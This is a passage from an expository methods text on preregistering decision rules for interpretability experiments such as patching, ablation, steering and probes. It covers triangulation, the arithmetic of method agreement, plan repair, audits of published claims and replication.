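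Some questions ended without an answer. Pinto had hoped to show that the half-effect dose is still measurable when the gain ratio fails because behaviour has reached its limit. No such case appeared, so the study lists the question as unanswered. In another experiment, agents either recomputed their activations on every turn or reused stored ones. Each version produced 7,400 outputs, but one covered 199 test items and the other 200. The plan required identical items, so Pinto left the main questions unscored and drew no conclusion about whether reuse matters. A better plan would have said that unmatched items would be dropped.

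A third group of outcomes could never have occurred. Pinto planned an experiment, for about $205, to test whether editing the agent's instructions would change the half-effect dose. A free preliminary check gave no way to rank the possible edits in any of six conditions, so Pinto did not run the experiment. Pinto could have run part of it by using only the first of the two points at which the check read the model's state, but refused because that would have meant choosing a point based on which one had passed.

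Pinto also checked whether the analysis code could produce every possible outcome. Across 299 decision rules, 12 possible outcomes in completed studies had no code to record them. Pinto classed four of these as defects. These four were the success and failure outcomes of two rules, so the code could not have recorded either result for those rules. After Pinto added the missing code, both predictions succeeded, but Pinto acknowledges that this was not a blind test. The first version of the search was defective and reported no problems. These audits matter more than usual because, according to Pinto, an AI system wrote the preregistrations, ran the experiments and scored the results.

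Sample size can also make an outcome unreachable. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* had 15 runs per condition. To conclude that written rules controlled the agents almost as well as a barrier they never crossed, the study needed a violation rate within ten percentage points of zero. It reports that 15 runs were too few to show this. Even with no violations, a true rate of 18 per cent would have remained plausible.

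The sentiment study could not establish practical absence with 61 pairs or fewer. With σ = 0.4, the 95 per cent interval would be more than 0.20 wide, so it could not fit within ±0.10 even if the estimate were zero. A researcher can find such problems before the test by running the analysis script on invented data for each row of the outcome table and checking that the script returns the right conclusion for each.

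### What fixed categories lose

Sorting results into categories discards information. Intervals of 0.49 to 0.61 and 0.51 to 0.63 represent almost the same evidence, but the first is undecided and the second passes. The categories also don't distinguish a narrow failure from a complete one.

Researchers can avoid most of this loss by reporting the estimate and the interval along with the category. Tomek and colleagues recommend always reporting effect sizes, ideally with a measure of uncertainty. They think yes-or-no rules are useful when a study has to control its error rate, as in clinical or preregistered research, but may be unnecessary in exploratory work. With the interval, a reader who thinks a recovery of 0.20 is enough can see that a result of 0.22 to 0.38 meets that lower standard. McCann's near miss is informative because the paper gives both the measured value and the threshold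 it missed.

Researchers would still need categories if they reported only the interval. They have to describe the result in the abstract, and "main carrier", "contributes to" and "no effect" are all categories. If the plan does not define these terms, the researchers will decide what they mean after seeing the result. Even with definitions, the boundaries between categories will be somewhat arbitrary, whatever the sample size.

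## When independent methods agree or disagree

A steering test can succeed for reasons unrelated to the claim, such as when a supposed sentiment direction represents review length instead. Agreement from a second method with different weaknesses can make such explanations less likely, so researchers like to report that patching, ablation and a probe all point to the same component. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the methods could fail in the same way and whether they address the same question.

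### Why agreement is evidence

In their classic paper on psychological tests, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) distinguish reliability, which is agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait, from validity, which is agreement between very different ways. Independence is a matter of degree, so most pairs of methods fall between these two extremes.

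One of Campbell and Fiske's examples is a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty and other traits using both classmates' ratings and a word-association test. Rated courtesy had a correlation of 0.74 with rated honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy on the test. The ratings seem to have depended more on the method than on the separate traits, perhaps because classmates had a general opinion of each child. Campbell and Fiske therefore also require measures of different traits to give different results.

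Interpretability researchers could run the same check. Suppose a researcher uses both patching and ablation to measure the effects of sentiment and of review length at every layer. If the patching results for sentiment resemble the patching results for length more than they resemble the ablation results for sentiment, the pattern across layers probably comes from the method.

The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the argument to science in general. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), he calls a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of obtaining it. He also asks researchers to find the conditions under which the agreement breaks down and to explain why. He warns that robustness can be illusory when methods that seem independent share a source of error.

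Epidemiologists call the deliberate use of several methods triangulation. In *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017) require at least two approaches that address the same causal question and have unrelated main sources of bias. They also ask researchers to state the direction of each bias where they can, and ideally to choose approaches whose biases point in opposite directions.

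*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* (Treur, Lukas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of breastfed children, who tend to do better on cognitive tests. Family wealth could explain the difference. Wealthier mothers are more likely to breastfeed in Britain, but in the Brazilian data poorer mothers were more likely to. If wealth were the whole explanation, the two countries should show opposite patterns, so finding the same pattern in both would count against that explanation.

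Lawlor and colleagues do not count several statistical analyses of one dataset as triangulation, because the same measurement errors and unmeasured differences between people affect every analysis. In *Triangulating evidence through the inclusion of genetically informed designs*, Munafò, Higgins and Davey Smith similarly recommend changing the study's design to complement statistical adjustment.

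Patching and ablation can be biased in opposite directions. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026), a single-author preprint, cites evidence that patching can overstate a component's importance and that ablation can understate it when later components compensate. If both methods find a large effect, neither bias easily explains the agreement. But ablation can also overstate importance by damaging unrelated computation, so the expected direction of bias depends on how the intervention is done.

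### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose that each method has a 5 per cent chance of passing a false claim and an 80 per cent chance of passing a true one, and that the methods' errors are independent. The rule for combining their results then determines how strongly an overall pass supports the claim.

| Rule | Chance that a false claim passes | Chance that a true claim passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
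|---|---|---|---|
| One method | 5% | 80% | 16 |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 64% | 256 |
| Any of three | 14.3% | 99.2% | 7 |
| At least two of three | 0.73% | 89.6% | 124 |
| All three | 0.0125% | 51.2% | 4,096 |

If each method has a 5 per cent chance of a false pass and their errors are independent, the chance that two methods both pass falsely is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. The chance that at least one of three passes falsely is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. A researcher who tries three methods and reports whichever one works is accepting a pass from any of the three, so that pass is weaker evidence than a pass from a single planned test.

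Requiring a claim to pass all three methods makes a pass very convincing, but with 80 per cent power per method, nearly half of true claims fail (0.80³ = 0.512). A failure under this rule is therefore weak evidence against the claim. To raise the combined power to 80 per cent, each method needs about 93 per cent power. With the earlier figures of σ = 0.4 and δ = 0.10, each method would need 188 prompts instead of 126.

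Requiring two of three methods to agree is better on both counts than using a single method. *Vindicating methodological triangulation* similarly concludes from voting theory that scientists who are unsure which method is best are more likely to get the right answer by combining methods than by committing to one, even if only one method suits the question. But voting makes sense only if the methods address the same question, and patching and ablation often address different ones.

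The figure of 0.25 per cent also depends heavily on independence. If p is each method's false-positive rate and ρ is the correlation between their false positives, the chance that both pass a false claim is:

P(both pass) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

| Correlation between errors | Chance that a false claim passes both | Likelihood ratio of a double pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 256 |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 90 |
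| 0.3 | 1.7% | 41 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 27 |
| 1 | 5% | 16 |

The last column assumes that the methods' failures to detect true claims are correlated to the same degree. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the rate of false passes, and with a correlation of 1 the second method adds no information.

A shared flaw limits how much adding methods can help. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that sentiment and length are so confounded in the prompts that every method passes a false claim. The chance that two otherwise independent methods both pass it is then 2.2 per cent, about nine times what it would be without the flaw. Adding more methods on the same prompts cannot reduce it below 2 per cent.

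Researchers can rarely estimate these correlations. Jonah Schupbach argues in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* that definitions based on probabilistic independence fail to capture the kind of diversity that makes a result robust, and prefers an account based on eliminating rival explanations. One way to apply this account is to list the other ways the first method could have produced its result, then ask which of them would have made the second method fail. For example, repeating the test on reviews of equal length would rule out the length explanation, but steering with a second direction derived from the same reviews would not.

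### What interpretability methods share

Most interpretability methods have more in common than you would expect from their names. For example, patching, ablation and steering may all use the same prompts, layer and metric. If the metric is the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", all three can appear to support a claim about "Paris" when they have only lowered the score for "Rome".

Attribution patching and activation patching are an extreme case, because one is an approximation of the other. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the difference between them. If M(a) is the output score when a component's activation is a, and δ is the change that the patch makes, the true effect is

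Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Attribution patching multiplies the change by the slope of the score at a:

estimate = ∇M · δ

The error is approximately ½δᵀHδ, where H, the Hessian, describes how the slope changes. If the estimate is 0.60 and this curvature term is −0.45, the corrected effect is 0.15. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the estimate to get a reliability score, here 0.75. A score near zero means the approximation is probably good, while a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

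According to Zhang and Wang, most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A researcher therefore cannot judge the approximation by examining only the component. In McCann's small network, attribution patching was sometimes negatively correlated with the effects it was supposed to predict.

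Attribution patching estimates the effect that activation patching measures directly, so agreement between them is evidence that the estimate was accurate. It adds almost nothing to the evidence for the claim being tested, because badly chosen prompts would distort both results equally. When the two disagree, the activation patching result should take precedence. Attribution patching is still useful for searching thousands of components and choosing a few to test directly.

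Methods can also share a fitted direction. Khemais removed a small set of directions from a component in two ways, by editing the model's weights and by changing the component's activation during a run. The two methods' scores never differed by more than 0.000008 logits, while typical scores were between 3.9 and 8.5 logits. Both methods used the same estimated directions, so any error in the estimate affected both equally and their agreement could not reveal it. When Khemais estimated the directions for one of the methods from different data, the median difference rose to as much as 0.69 logits and the largest difference was 6.6.

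The same problem would arise if the sentiment study added a direction in one test and erased it in another, because an error in fitting the direction would affect both tests. The researcher could instead fit a separate direction on each half of the exploratory reviews and use one in each test. This would reveal errors due to the choice of reviews, but not a confusion between sentiment and length that affected the whole collection.

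A method's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared ways of ranking the rows of a model's weight matrices by importance. Each row produces one number in a layer's output. They removed the 30 per cent of rows that each method ranked lowest and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. In Llama-3.1-8B, ranking rows by average activation gave almost the same order with 8 text samples as with 128 (a correlation of 0.994), but removing the lowest-ranked rows raised perplexity to about 140,000. Integrated gradients gave a less stable ranking (a correlation of 0.965), but removing its lowest-ranked rows gave a perplexity of only 98. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the activation ranking was reliable but not valid.

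Agreement between different methods was more useful in the same experiment. Eswar and colleagues also used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output backwards through the network and divides the credit among the network's components. Removing the rows this method ranked lowest gave a perplexity of 830, compared with 10.7 when they removed only rows that both it and integrated gradients ranked in the bottom 30 per cent. Part of that advantage may come from removing fewer rows, since the two methods' lists overlap only partly.

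Two methods can find different components and both be right. When Eswar and colleagues looked for rows whose removal would make chat models refuse requests about hate and crime, the two methods selected largely different sets. Removing either set had the intended effect, while removing random rows from the same layers did not. If the plan had required both methods to select the same rows, this result would have counted as a failure even though both sets worked. When the claim is that a set of components is sufficient, agreement should mean that both sets pass the same causal test. The sets need to match only if the claim is that one particular set is the mechanism.

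### Why patching and ablation can both be right

Suppose a model answers "yes" when a score is above zero and "no" when it is below. Three components each add 2 points in the clean run and nothing in the corrupted run, and the rest of the model contributes −1. Ablation sets a component's contribution to zero.

| Intervention | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None, clean run | 5 | Yes |
| None, corrupted run | −1 | No |
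| Patch one clean component into the corrupted run | 1 | Yes |
| Ablate one component in the clean run | 3 | Yes |
| Ablate two components in the clean run | 1 | Yes |
| Ablate all three components in the clean run | −1 | No |

Any one of the three components can change the answer to "yes" by itself, but removing one doesn't change it back because the other two are enough. A researcher might conclude from patching alone that each component is decisive, or from single ablations alone that each is irrelevant. Ablating all three together shows that the model needs at least one of them to answer "yes".

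In this example, the patch and the ablation agree if the researcher reports the score instead of the answer. The patch raises the score by 2 and the ablation lowers it by 2, each a third of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. The same patch would therefore lead to different conclusions under a plan that counts changed answers and a plan that requires a recovery of 0.50.

Khemais proves that the two methods can also disagree about the score. The proof assumes that components add independently to the output. If α is a component's activation and β is the effect of one unit of that activation on the score, the changes are:

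patching: β × (α on the clean prompt − α on the corrupted prompt)

ablating in the corrupted run: −β × (α on the corrupted prompt)

The size of a component's patching effect doesn't limit the size of its ablation effect, or vice versa, because patching depends on how much the component's activation differs between the two prompts, while ablation depends on how active the component already is. Patching a component with an activation of 10 on both prompts has no effect, because the replacement is identical to the original, but ablating it can change the score a lot. In the table's example, ablating a component in the corrupted run changes nothing because its contribution there is already zero.

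Khemais gives an example in which the two methods reach opposite conclusions. Each component has an activation of 1 on the clean prompt and −0.5 on the corrupted one. The corrupted score is −1. Patching any one component raises it to 0.5, while ablating any one raises it only to −0.5, so only patching flips the decision. Khemais attributes this to redundancy, but the same calculation works with a single component, because ablation changes the activation by 0.5 and patching changes it by 1.5.

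The disagreement was milder in a test on a trained network. Khemais trained small transformers to look up values by their keys, with a marker showing whether the displayed key was literal or had to be decoded first. In one network, patching the first MLP layer had a median recovery of 1.043 and changed the answer in 85 per cent of cases. After Khemais ablated the weights feeding that layer's output, the network still answered 57 per cent of the affected inputs correctly. The layer was sufficient to switch the answer, but the network could often do without it. Failure on 43 per cent of those inputs is still a substantial effect, so the two methods would have counted as agreeing under a plan that required only some loss of accuracy.

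In the additive model, a recovery above 1 means that something else in the network pushes the score in the opposite direction. Khemais interprets the recovery above 1 as a sign of redundancy, but the model doesn't support this. If several components push the score in the same direction, each accounts for only part of the gap, as in the example with three components.

Joint ablation can settle some of these cases, but it can also change the kind of error a model makes. In another of Khemais's networks, ablating one attention head made the network decode keys that it should have read literally, on 93 per cent of inputs. Ablating the same head together with an MLP instead made the network read encoded keys literally on 98 per cent of inputs, while it handled literal keys almost perfectly. A plan for a joint ablation should therefore state which wrong answer the researchers expect.

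Self-repair, in which later components compensate for the ablated one, can also make ablation find a smaller effect than patching. But the two methods can disagree even in the additive model, which does not include self-repair, so disagreement alone does not show that self-repair occurred.

### When a probe and an intervention disagree

A probe can succeed where an intervention on the same activations has little effect. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, trained probes on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer a reasoning problem correctly, then tested them on other models, where their accuracy averaged 66 per cent. When they removed the part of the activations that the probes relied on, only 1.5 per cent of answers changed, or 5.5 per cent in a test limited to problems that most of the models had solved. They concluded that the models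 shared information about correctness but made little use of it.

The evidence for this is weaker than the contrast suggests. Always predicting the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 per cent of the time. The probes did only about three percentage points better, so there may have been little information to remove. The measured outcome is also a poor test of whether the model uses this information, because a model could represent how likely it is to be right but use that only when asked how confident it is, not when choosing an answer.

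Eftekharizadeh's study of the planted cue is a better example, because editing along the fitted directions had very little effect even though they captured the cue almost perfectly.

The opposite disagreement also occurs, as when the patch in the landmark experiment detected information that the logit lens missed. The logit lens can detect only information that is already in the form of an output token, and a linear probe can miss information that later layers can use. An intervention does not require the researcher to know the information's format.

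A probe and an intervention can give different results without contradicting each other because they test different things. An intervention that succeeds where a probe fails supports a causal claim but does not show what information the activation carries. When the two disagree, researchers should not average the results or rely only on the more favourable one.

### Locating a fact and editing it

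The best-known disagreement between methods is about facts stored in language models. Meng and colleagues located facts by adding noise to a prompt and restoring activations, then used the results to decide which weights to edit. It seemed natural that the best place to change a fact would be where the model recalled it.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues tested this assumption fact by fact. They found almost no relationship between how large an effect restoration had at a layer and how well an edit at that layer worked. Edits often succeeded in layers where restoration had little effect. They then tried several versions of the editing task, some designed to resemble the localisation experiment more closely. One version showed a relationship, but which layer was edited predicted success much better than the restoration effect did.

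The finding does not show that the localisation was wrong. Restoring an activation tests whether information passing through a layer can recover an answer, whereas an edit tests whether changing the layer's weights can force a new one. The edit may work by overriding the original computation. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar gap in their work on sign errors. A researcher who uses localisation to choose an edit should treat the edit's success as a separate prediction.

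### The subspace patching illusion

Patching along a single direction can have a large effect even if the model does not normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described how this happens in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). In a simple example, u and w are perpendicular directions of length one. The clean and corrupted activations differ by 4 units along u but are equal along w. No later part of the model responds to u, and the output rises by 1 for each unit along w. Patching either direction alone therefore has no effect on the output.

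Now suppose the researcher patches along the direction halfway between them:

v = (u + w) / √2

The two activations differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds (4/√2) × v, which equals 2u + 2w. The 2 units along w raise the output by 2. The difference along u made the patch move the activation along w, which changing the prompt never did.

A search for the direction with the largest patching effect could easily select v. A probe along v would also succeed, because v includes part of u, where the prompts differ. The probe and the patch would then agree for a misleading reason. Khemais notes that the illusion can also pass the usual checks for sufficiency and necessity. In this example, replacing the whole activation would reveal the problem, because doing so would add 4u and have no effect. A researcher should be suspicious whenever patching one direction has a much larger effect than patching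 the whole activation. In a real model, this comparison is less conclusive because the effects of other directions may cancel out.

Makelov and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism helps explain the results on editing facts. An edit could succeed at a layer where restoring natural activations has no effect, because the edit activates a pathway that is normally dormant there.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed this account of the illusion in a 2024 reply. They argue that even intuitively good explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' formal definition. They also attribute the illusions observed in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. However, they credit the examples with advancing the field.

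The reply disputes the word "illusion" and how often the problem arises, but the arithmetic above holds either way. A plan can avoid relying on either side's definition by stating what the claim requires. A claim that a direction can control the output doesn't depend on whether the pathway is normally dormant. If the claim is that the model uses the direction, the plan should also require that the part of the direction that affects the output varies between ordinary prompts.

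### Writing the agreement rule beforehand

Treur and colleagues recommend planning triangulation before running any of the methods. They ask researchers to specify, for each method, the exact question it answers, the likely effects of its biases, and the expected results. Without such a plan, a researcher can describe agreement as confirmation and disagreement as evidence of complexity.

You et al. used a simple rule of this kind by requiring patches in both directions to succeed. But both patches used the same questions, layers and metric, so their agreement did little to rule out errors in any of these.

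In the sentiment study, the plan could give each method a separate question and role.

| Method | Question | Result expected if the claim is true | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the direction on unfavourable reviews | Can the direction produce most of the effect? | Recovery of at least 0.50 | Decides whether it is a "main carrier" |
| Erase the direction on favourable reviews | Does the model depend on it? | Score falls by at least 0.25 of the gap | Decides whether the paper may say that the model "depends on" it |
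| Erase the direction and two named backups together | Do the backups hide that dependence? | More damage than the separate erasures combined, by a stated margin | Used only if erasing the direction alone has practically no effect |
| Probe reviews from a different website | Does the direction track sentiment beyond the original reviews? | Accuracy above that of a probe for review length | Limits how widely the claim applies |

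The thresholds for adding and erasing differ because the interventions differ in size. Suppose erasing replaces the activation along the direction with its average over favourable and unfavourable reviews. If the two kinds are equally common, the average lies halfway between their typical values, so erasing moves the activation only half the distance between them. Erasing a direction responsible for half of the effect would then lower the score by about a quarter of the gap. The equivalence range should shrink from ±0.10 to ±0.05 for the same reason. Using 0.50 for both methods would create disagreements that come only from the difference in intervention size.

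The plan can then state what each pattern means.

| Adding the direction | Erasing it alone | Erasing it with the backups | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Not used | A main carrier on which the model depends |
| Passes | Practically no effect | Passes | A main carrier whose loss the backups can cover |
| Passes | Practically no effect | Practically no effect | The direction can drive the answer, but there is no evidence that the unsteered model needs it |
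| Fails | Passes | Not used | The model depends on the direction, but it is not a main carrier |
| Fails | Practically no effect | Not used | The claim fails |
| Any other combination | | | Report each result and leave the combined claim undecided |

Every pass also requires the direction to beat its controls. This matters especially in the fourth row, where erasing the direction might have caused general damage.

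Only the test that adds the direction decides whether it is a main carrier, so the other methods give the claim no extra chances to pass. They can only add to or restrict what the researcher says about the direction. The stronger conclusion in the first row requires two passes. If each test has 80 per cent power and their errors are independent, the study would reach that conclusion only 64 per cent of the time when it is true. A researcher who wants to publish it should use a sample large enough that both tests are likely to pass together.

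## Recording, changing and reporting the plan

Readers can rely on a decision rule only if they can check that the researcher wrote it before the test and then followed it. That takes careful record-keeping, especially in interpretability research, where the experiment is a program that may run in minutes.

### The order of work

A confirmatory study of a patching or steering claim can follow six steps:

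1. Explore freely, and log every metric, layer and set of prompts along the way.
2. Write the claim, the decision rule and the table of outcomes.
3. Run the complete script on exploratory prompts to find faults, and discard the results.
4. Freeze the plan, script and prompts, and deposit them somewhere that dates them.
5. Run the test split once.
6. Report the outcome of every registered test, then any later analyses under a separate heading.

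*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) splits the plan for a machine learning study into two forms. Researchers complete the first before they train any model, recording the question, outcome, data, metrics and methods they will compare. They complete the second after development but before the test, recording the final method and settings, any earlier use of the test data, planned secondary analyses, and changes since the first form.

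The first form addresses the problem of researchers choosing a version of the question that makes their results look good. A test split cannot prevent this, because they can do it without touching the test data. Hofman and colleagues cite work on predicting how widely people will share a social media post. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least 10 re-posts was almost 100 per cent accurate, largely because few posts reach that number. A model that predicted the number of re-posts explained only about 35 per cent of the variation. Interpretability projects often start without a question precise enough for the first form, so researchers have to record in the log of exploratory work which versions of the question they tried.

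Hofman and colleagues suggest committing the forms to the project's code repository, which takes almost no effort. But the date on a git commit comes from the researcher's own computer. A registry such as OSF or Zenodo adds a date the researcher does not control.

Researchers can find it hard to use the test split only once, even when they have planned to. Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use the forms to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. One student registered a way of filling in missing values and later preferred another, but kept to the plan. Hofman and colleagues then asked the students what they would do if the test result was worse than expected. Three said they would have kept to the plan, but the other three described changing the model and testing it again on the same data. Six students from one university are too few to estimate how common this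 is, but all of them had just heard an explanation of preregistration. Enforcing the limit in software is safer than relying on a promise. In their studies of scheduling, payments and task assignment, Chen and colleagues used a counter that let the program evaluate each rule on the held-out data only once.

### What a usable plan contains

The table lists the parts of a plan for the sentiment study. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it shows whether anyone has changed the file.

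| Part | What to record | In the sentiment study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and numerical precision | The hash of the downloaded weights |
| Prompts | The full text, or the generator and its random seed | A file of 208 new pairs of reviews |
| Intervention | Component, layer, token position, replacement or direction, and strength | A stored direction, added at one layer to the last token of each review |
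| Decision rule | Score, threshold, equivalence range and type of interval | Unclipped recovery, 0.50, ±0.10, and a 95 per cent interval |
| Controls and checks | Each control, the margin it sets, and each check that the experiment works | Random and shuffled-label directions that move the activation equally far, and the four sensitivity checks |
| Exclusions | Which prompts or answers to drop | Pairs whose clean and corrupted scores differ by less than 1 logit |
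| Stopping | Number of tests and of looks at the results | All 208 pairs, one look |
| If something fails | The consequence of each failed check | Report the run as uninformative and redesign on exploratory reviews |
| History | What the researcher has already tried | For example, 12 layers, 3 metrics and 5 wordings of the labelling prompt |
| Report | The conclusion for each outcome | The outcome table |

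Ordinary preregistration forms are most likely to lack the history of what the researcher tried before writing the plan. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, asks for this history in a template for behavioural studies of language models. It is fine to try fifteen wordings of a prompt, but the researcher may have kept the one in the plan because it gave the expected result. Vaccaro also allows plans with stages, as long as the researcher sets the rules for moving between them in advance. An example of such a rule is to add 500 tokens of context if accuracy in a pilot is below 20 per cent.

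No written plan covers every choice. Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* describes a study of medical researchers in the Netherlands who made some decisions without noticing that there were alternatives, so they could not have registered those decisions. Interpretability researchers have an advantage because a finished script determines every choice that affects the calculation, including those its author never considered. Freezing the script along with the plan therefore records choices that the written plan omits.

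### Repairing a defective plan

When researchers freeze a script, they also freeze any faults in it. In *Patching the Protocol*, Chen and colleagues describe one repair to each of their three frozen studies. None of these is an interpretability experiment, but they have the same problem as patching studies, which is that much of the plan is a running program.

The first defect crashed the scheduling study, which used pairs of problems, one for training and one held out. The plan required the program to replace any problem that the baseline method could not schedule within 40 days, but the code applied this rule only to the training problems. After completing 37 pairs, the study stopped at a held-out problem that should have been replaced. Chen and colleagues made the code follow the plan. They then confirmed that the baseline method could schedule the held-out problem in each of the 37 pairs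 within 40 days, so the defect could not have affected those results. They published this check so that readers can rerun it.

The second defect was a budget too small for any payment rule to pass. The payment study had 20 workers and a budget of 50, and no honest worker was to lose money. The worker with the highest costs needed a payment of 3.0. Workers could gain by lying if payments depended on their reports, so everyone had to receive 3.0, for a total of 60. A trial with one pair of problems exposed the defect before data collection, and Chen and colleagues raised the budget to 100. Otherwise, they might have concluded that language models cannot design payment rules.

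The third was a measurement error. In the task-assignment study, the scoring code altered the batch of tasks it was scoring, so each candidate rule started from the state the previous one had left. Every candidate got the same score. The program gave no error message, and only debugging before the study revealed the fault.

A steering study could have all three kinds of defect.

| Defect | Example in a steering study | Repair before the test | Repair after the test |
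|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | The script stops when paired prompts have different numbers of tokens | Fix it and record the change | Fix it and publish a check that the finished results are unaffected |
| Impossible parameter | The sample is too small for any interval to fit within the equivalence range | Enlarge the sample and explain the new size | Report that the outcome was unreachable, and run a new study |
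| Silent measurement error | The steering direction stays switched on during the next baseline run | Fix it and test that repeated baseline runs agree | Withdraw the affected results and repeat the test on new prompts |

The silent error in the table would make the steered and baseline scores identical, and the researcher might report that the effect was practically absent. No check on the finished results could correct them, because the script never measured a true baseline. Chen and colleagues argue that measurement errors generally cannot be corrected from finished results, but they present this as a conjecture because the crash was the only problem they repaired after data collection had begun.

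They recorded each repair and its effect on existing data in a dated log that keeps all earlier entries. They also prohibited changes to criteria, thresholds or scoring rules once data collection had begun. If the researchers in the sentiment study realised after the test that 0.50 was a poor threshold, they would still report the result against 0.50. They could also report the result under a better threshold, labelled as a later analysis, and test that threshold on new reviews.

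A test can become easier or harder even if its threshold stays the same. The payment task was possible with any budget of 60 or more, but a budget of 100 allows more rules than one of 60. In the task-assignment study, Chen and colleagues changed the number of tasks from 50 to 60. They had rejected 80 and 100, saying that both exceeded the workers' total capacity of 90, but only 100 does. They acknowledge that they chose the new values by judgement, without a rule set beforehand. A plan could require the smallest change that makes every outcome possible, or require results to be reported at several values.

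Researchers also look harder for errors after an unwelcome result. If they audit the code only when a claim fails, they will correct the errors that hurt the claim and keep those that helped it. Auditing before the test avoids this. All three cases come from one research programme that Chen and colleagues audited themselves, so they illustrate the method but do not show how well it works elsewhere.

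### What published papers disclose

Two audits from 2026 compare the causal claims in interpretability papers with the support for them. Neither counted how many papers had set their criteria in advance.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked ten papers on circuits, patching, probes and related methods for the assumptions that would justify a causal conclusion, such as that a patch does not activate a normally dormant pathway. None had a section on these assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. Three tested how sensitive their conclusions were to an assumption, but none included a test that could have refuted an assumption. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as sufficient support for a causal claim, and three more did so with caveats.

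Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately and a single coder classified them, so we cannot use the counts to estimate how common these habits are. Lin and Liu also extended the analysis to 30 papers, using two coders who saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. The coders found no section on assumptions in any paper, but this is weak evidence because abstracts would not normally reveal one. Their agreement on whether papers disclosed assumptions was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers substituted a measure for an assumption.

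The second audit, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), covers 186 claims from 50 papers. It places each method and each claim on one of three levels. The lowest is association, such as a probe's accuracy, and the next is the effect of an intervention, such as patching. The highest is the counterfactual, or what would have happened on a particular input. A claim has a gap if it is worded at a higher level than its method. For example, "This is the circuit" implies that no other circuit would suffice, which patching cannot establish.

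Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, did the original coding under human supervision and identified a gap in 53.5 per cent of claims. The figure falls to 47.0 per cent if phrases such as "the circuit" count as convention. Claims in the rest of the papers had gaps as often as claims in the abstracts, so the brevity of abstracts does not explain the gaps.

Joshi and colleagues then had seven language models classify the same claims independently. Before seeing the data, they set an agreement threshold of 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement on the level of the method met the threshold at 0.66, but agreement on the level of the claim missed it at 0.56. They report the miss and describe the agreement as moderate. The 95 per cent intervals were 0.53 to 0.77 and 0.48 to 0.62, and both include 0.6, so the contrast between the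 two results is weaker than it looks. If the rule had required the whole interval to exceed the threshold, neither result would have passed.

The low agreement affects the headline figure, the share of claims with a gap, which ranged from 34 to 66 per cent across the seven models. The coding rules also place "encodes" on the highest level, while the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. A researcher who followed the checklist could use "encodes" for a probe result and still get the largest possible gap from the coders.

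Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. One widely cited paper they used to calibrate the coding claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm. That claim went beyond what its method could show, but several groups have since replicated the paper's results.

### Replication

Replication by other researchers tests a finding more severely than the original team's own plan, because they make their own choices and have less reason to want the same answer. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that each was partly right and that differences in experimental method had made the two impossible to compare. If the first two teams had used the same intervention and score, the disagreement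 might have shown up as a single failed criterion.

Organised replication is only beginning. Second Look Research aims to publish open replications of interpretability and AI safety studies in one place. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes a public platform for replications, negative results and partial results, which otherwise end up in forum posts and chat servers. It also warns that guidelines can create a false sense of rigour if reviewers treat them as a test of correctness. Researchers sometimes re-examine earlier findings as part of new work, as Shi and colleagues did when they applied stricter tests to four circuits that other researchers had found. Such work tends to concentrate on a few well-known results, especially the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small.

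### Evidence from other fields

The theoretical case for preregistration is strong. Maziarz cites a 2011 study in which Simmons and colleagues simulated five liberties that psychologists commonly take, such as choosing between two outcome measures or adding more participants. Together, these liberties raised the false-positive rate from 5 per cent to over 60 per cent. A plan that rules them out should bring the rate back to 5 per cent if researchers follow it.

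Journals accept registered reports before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports.

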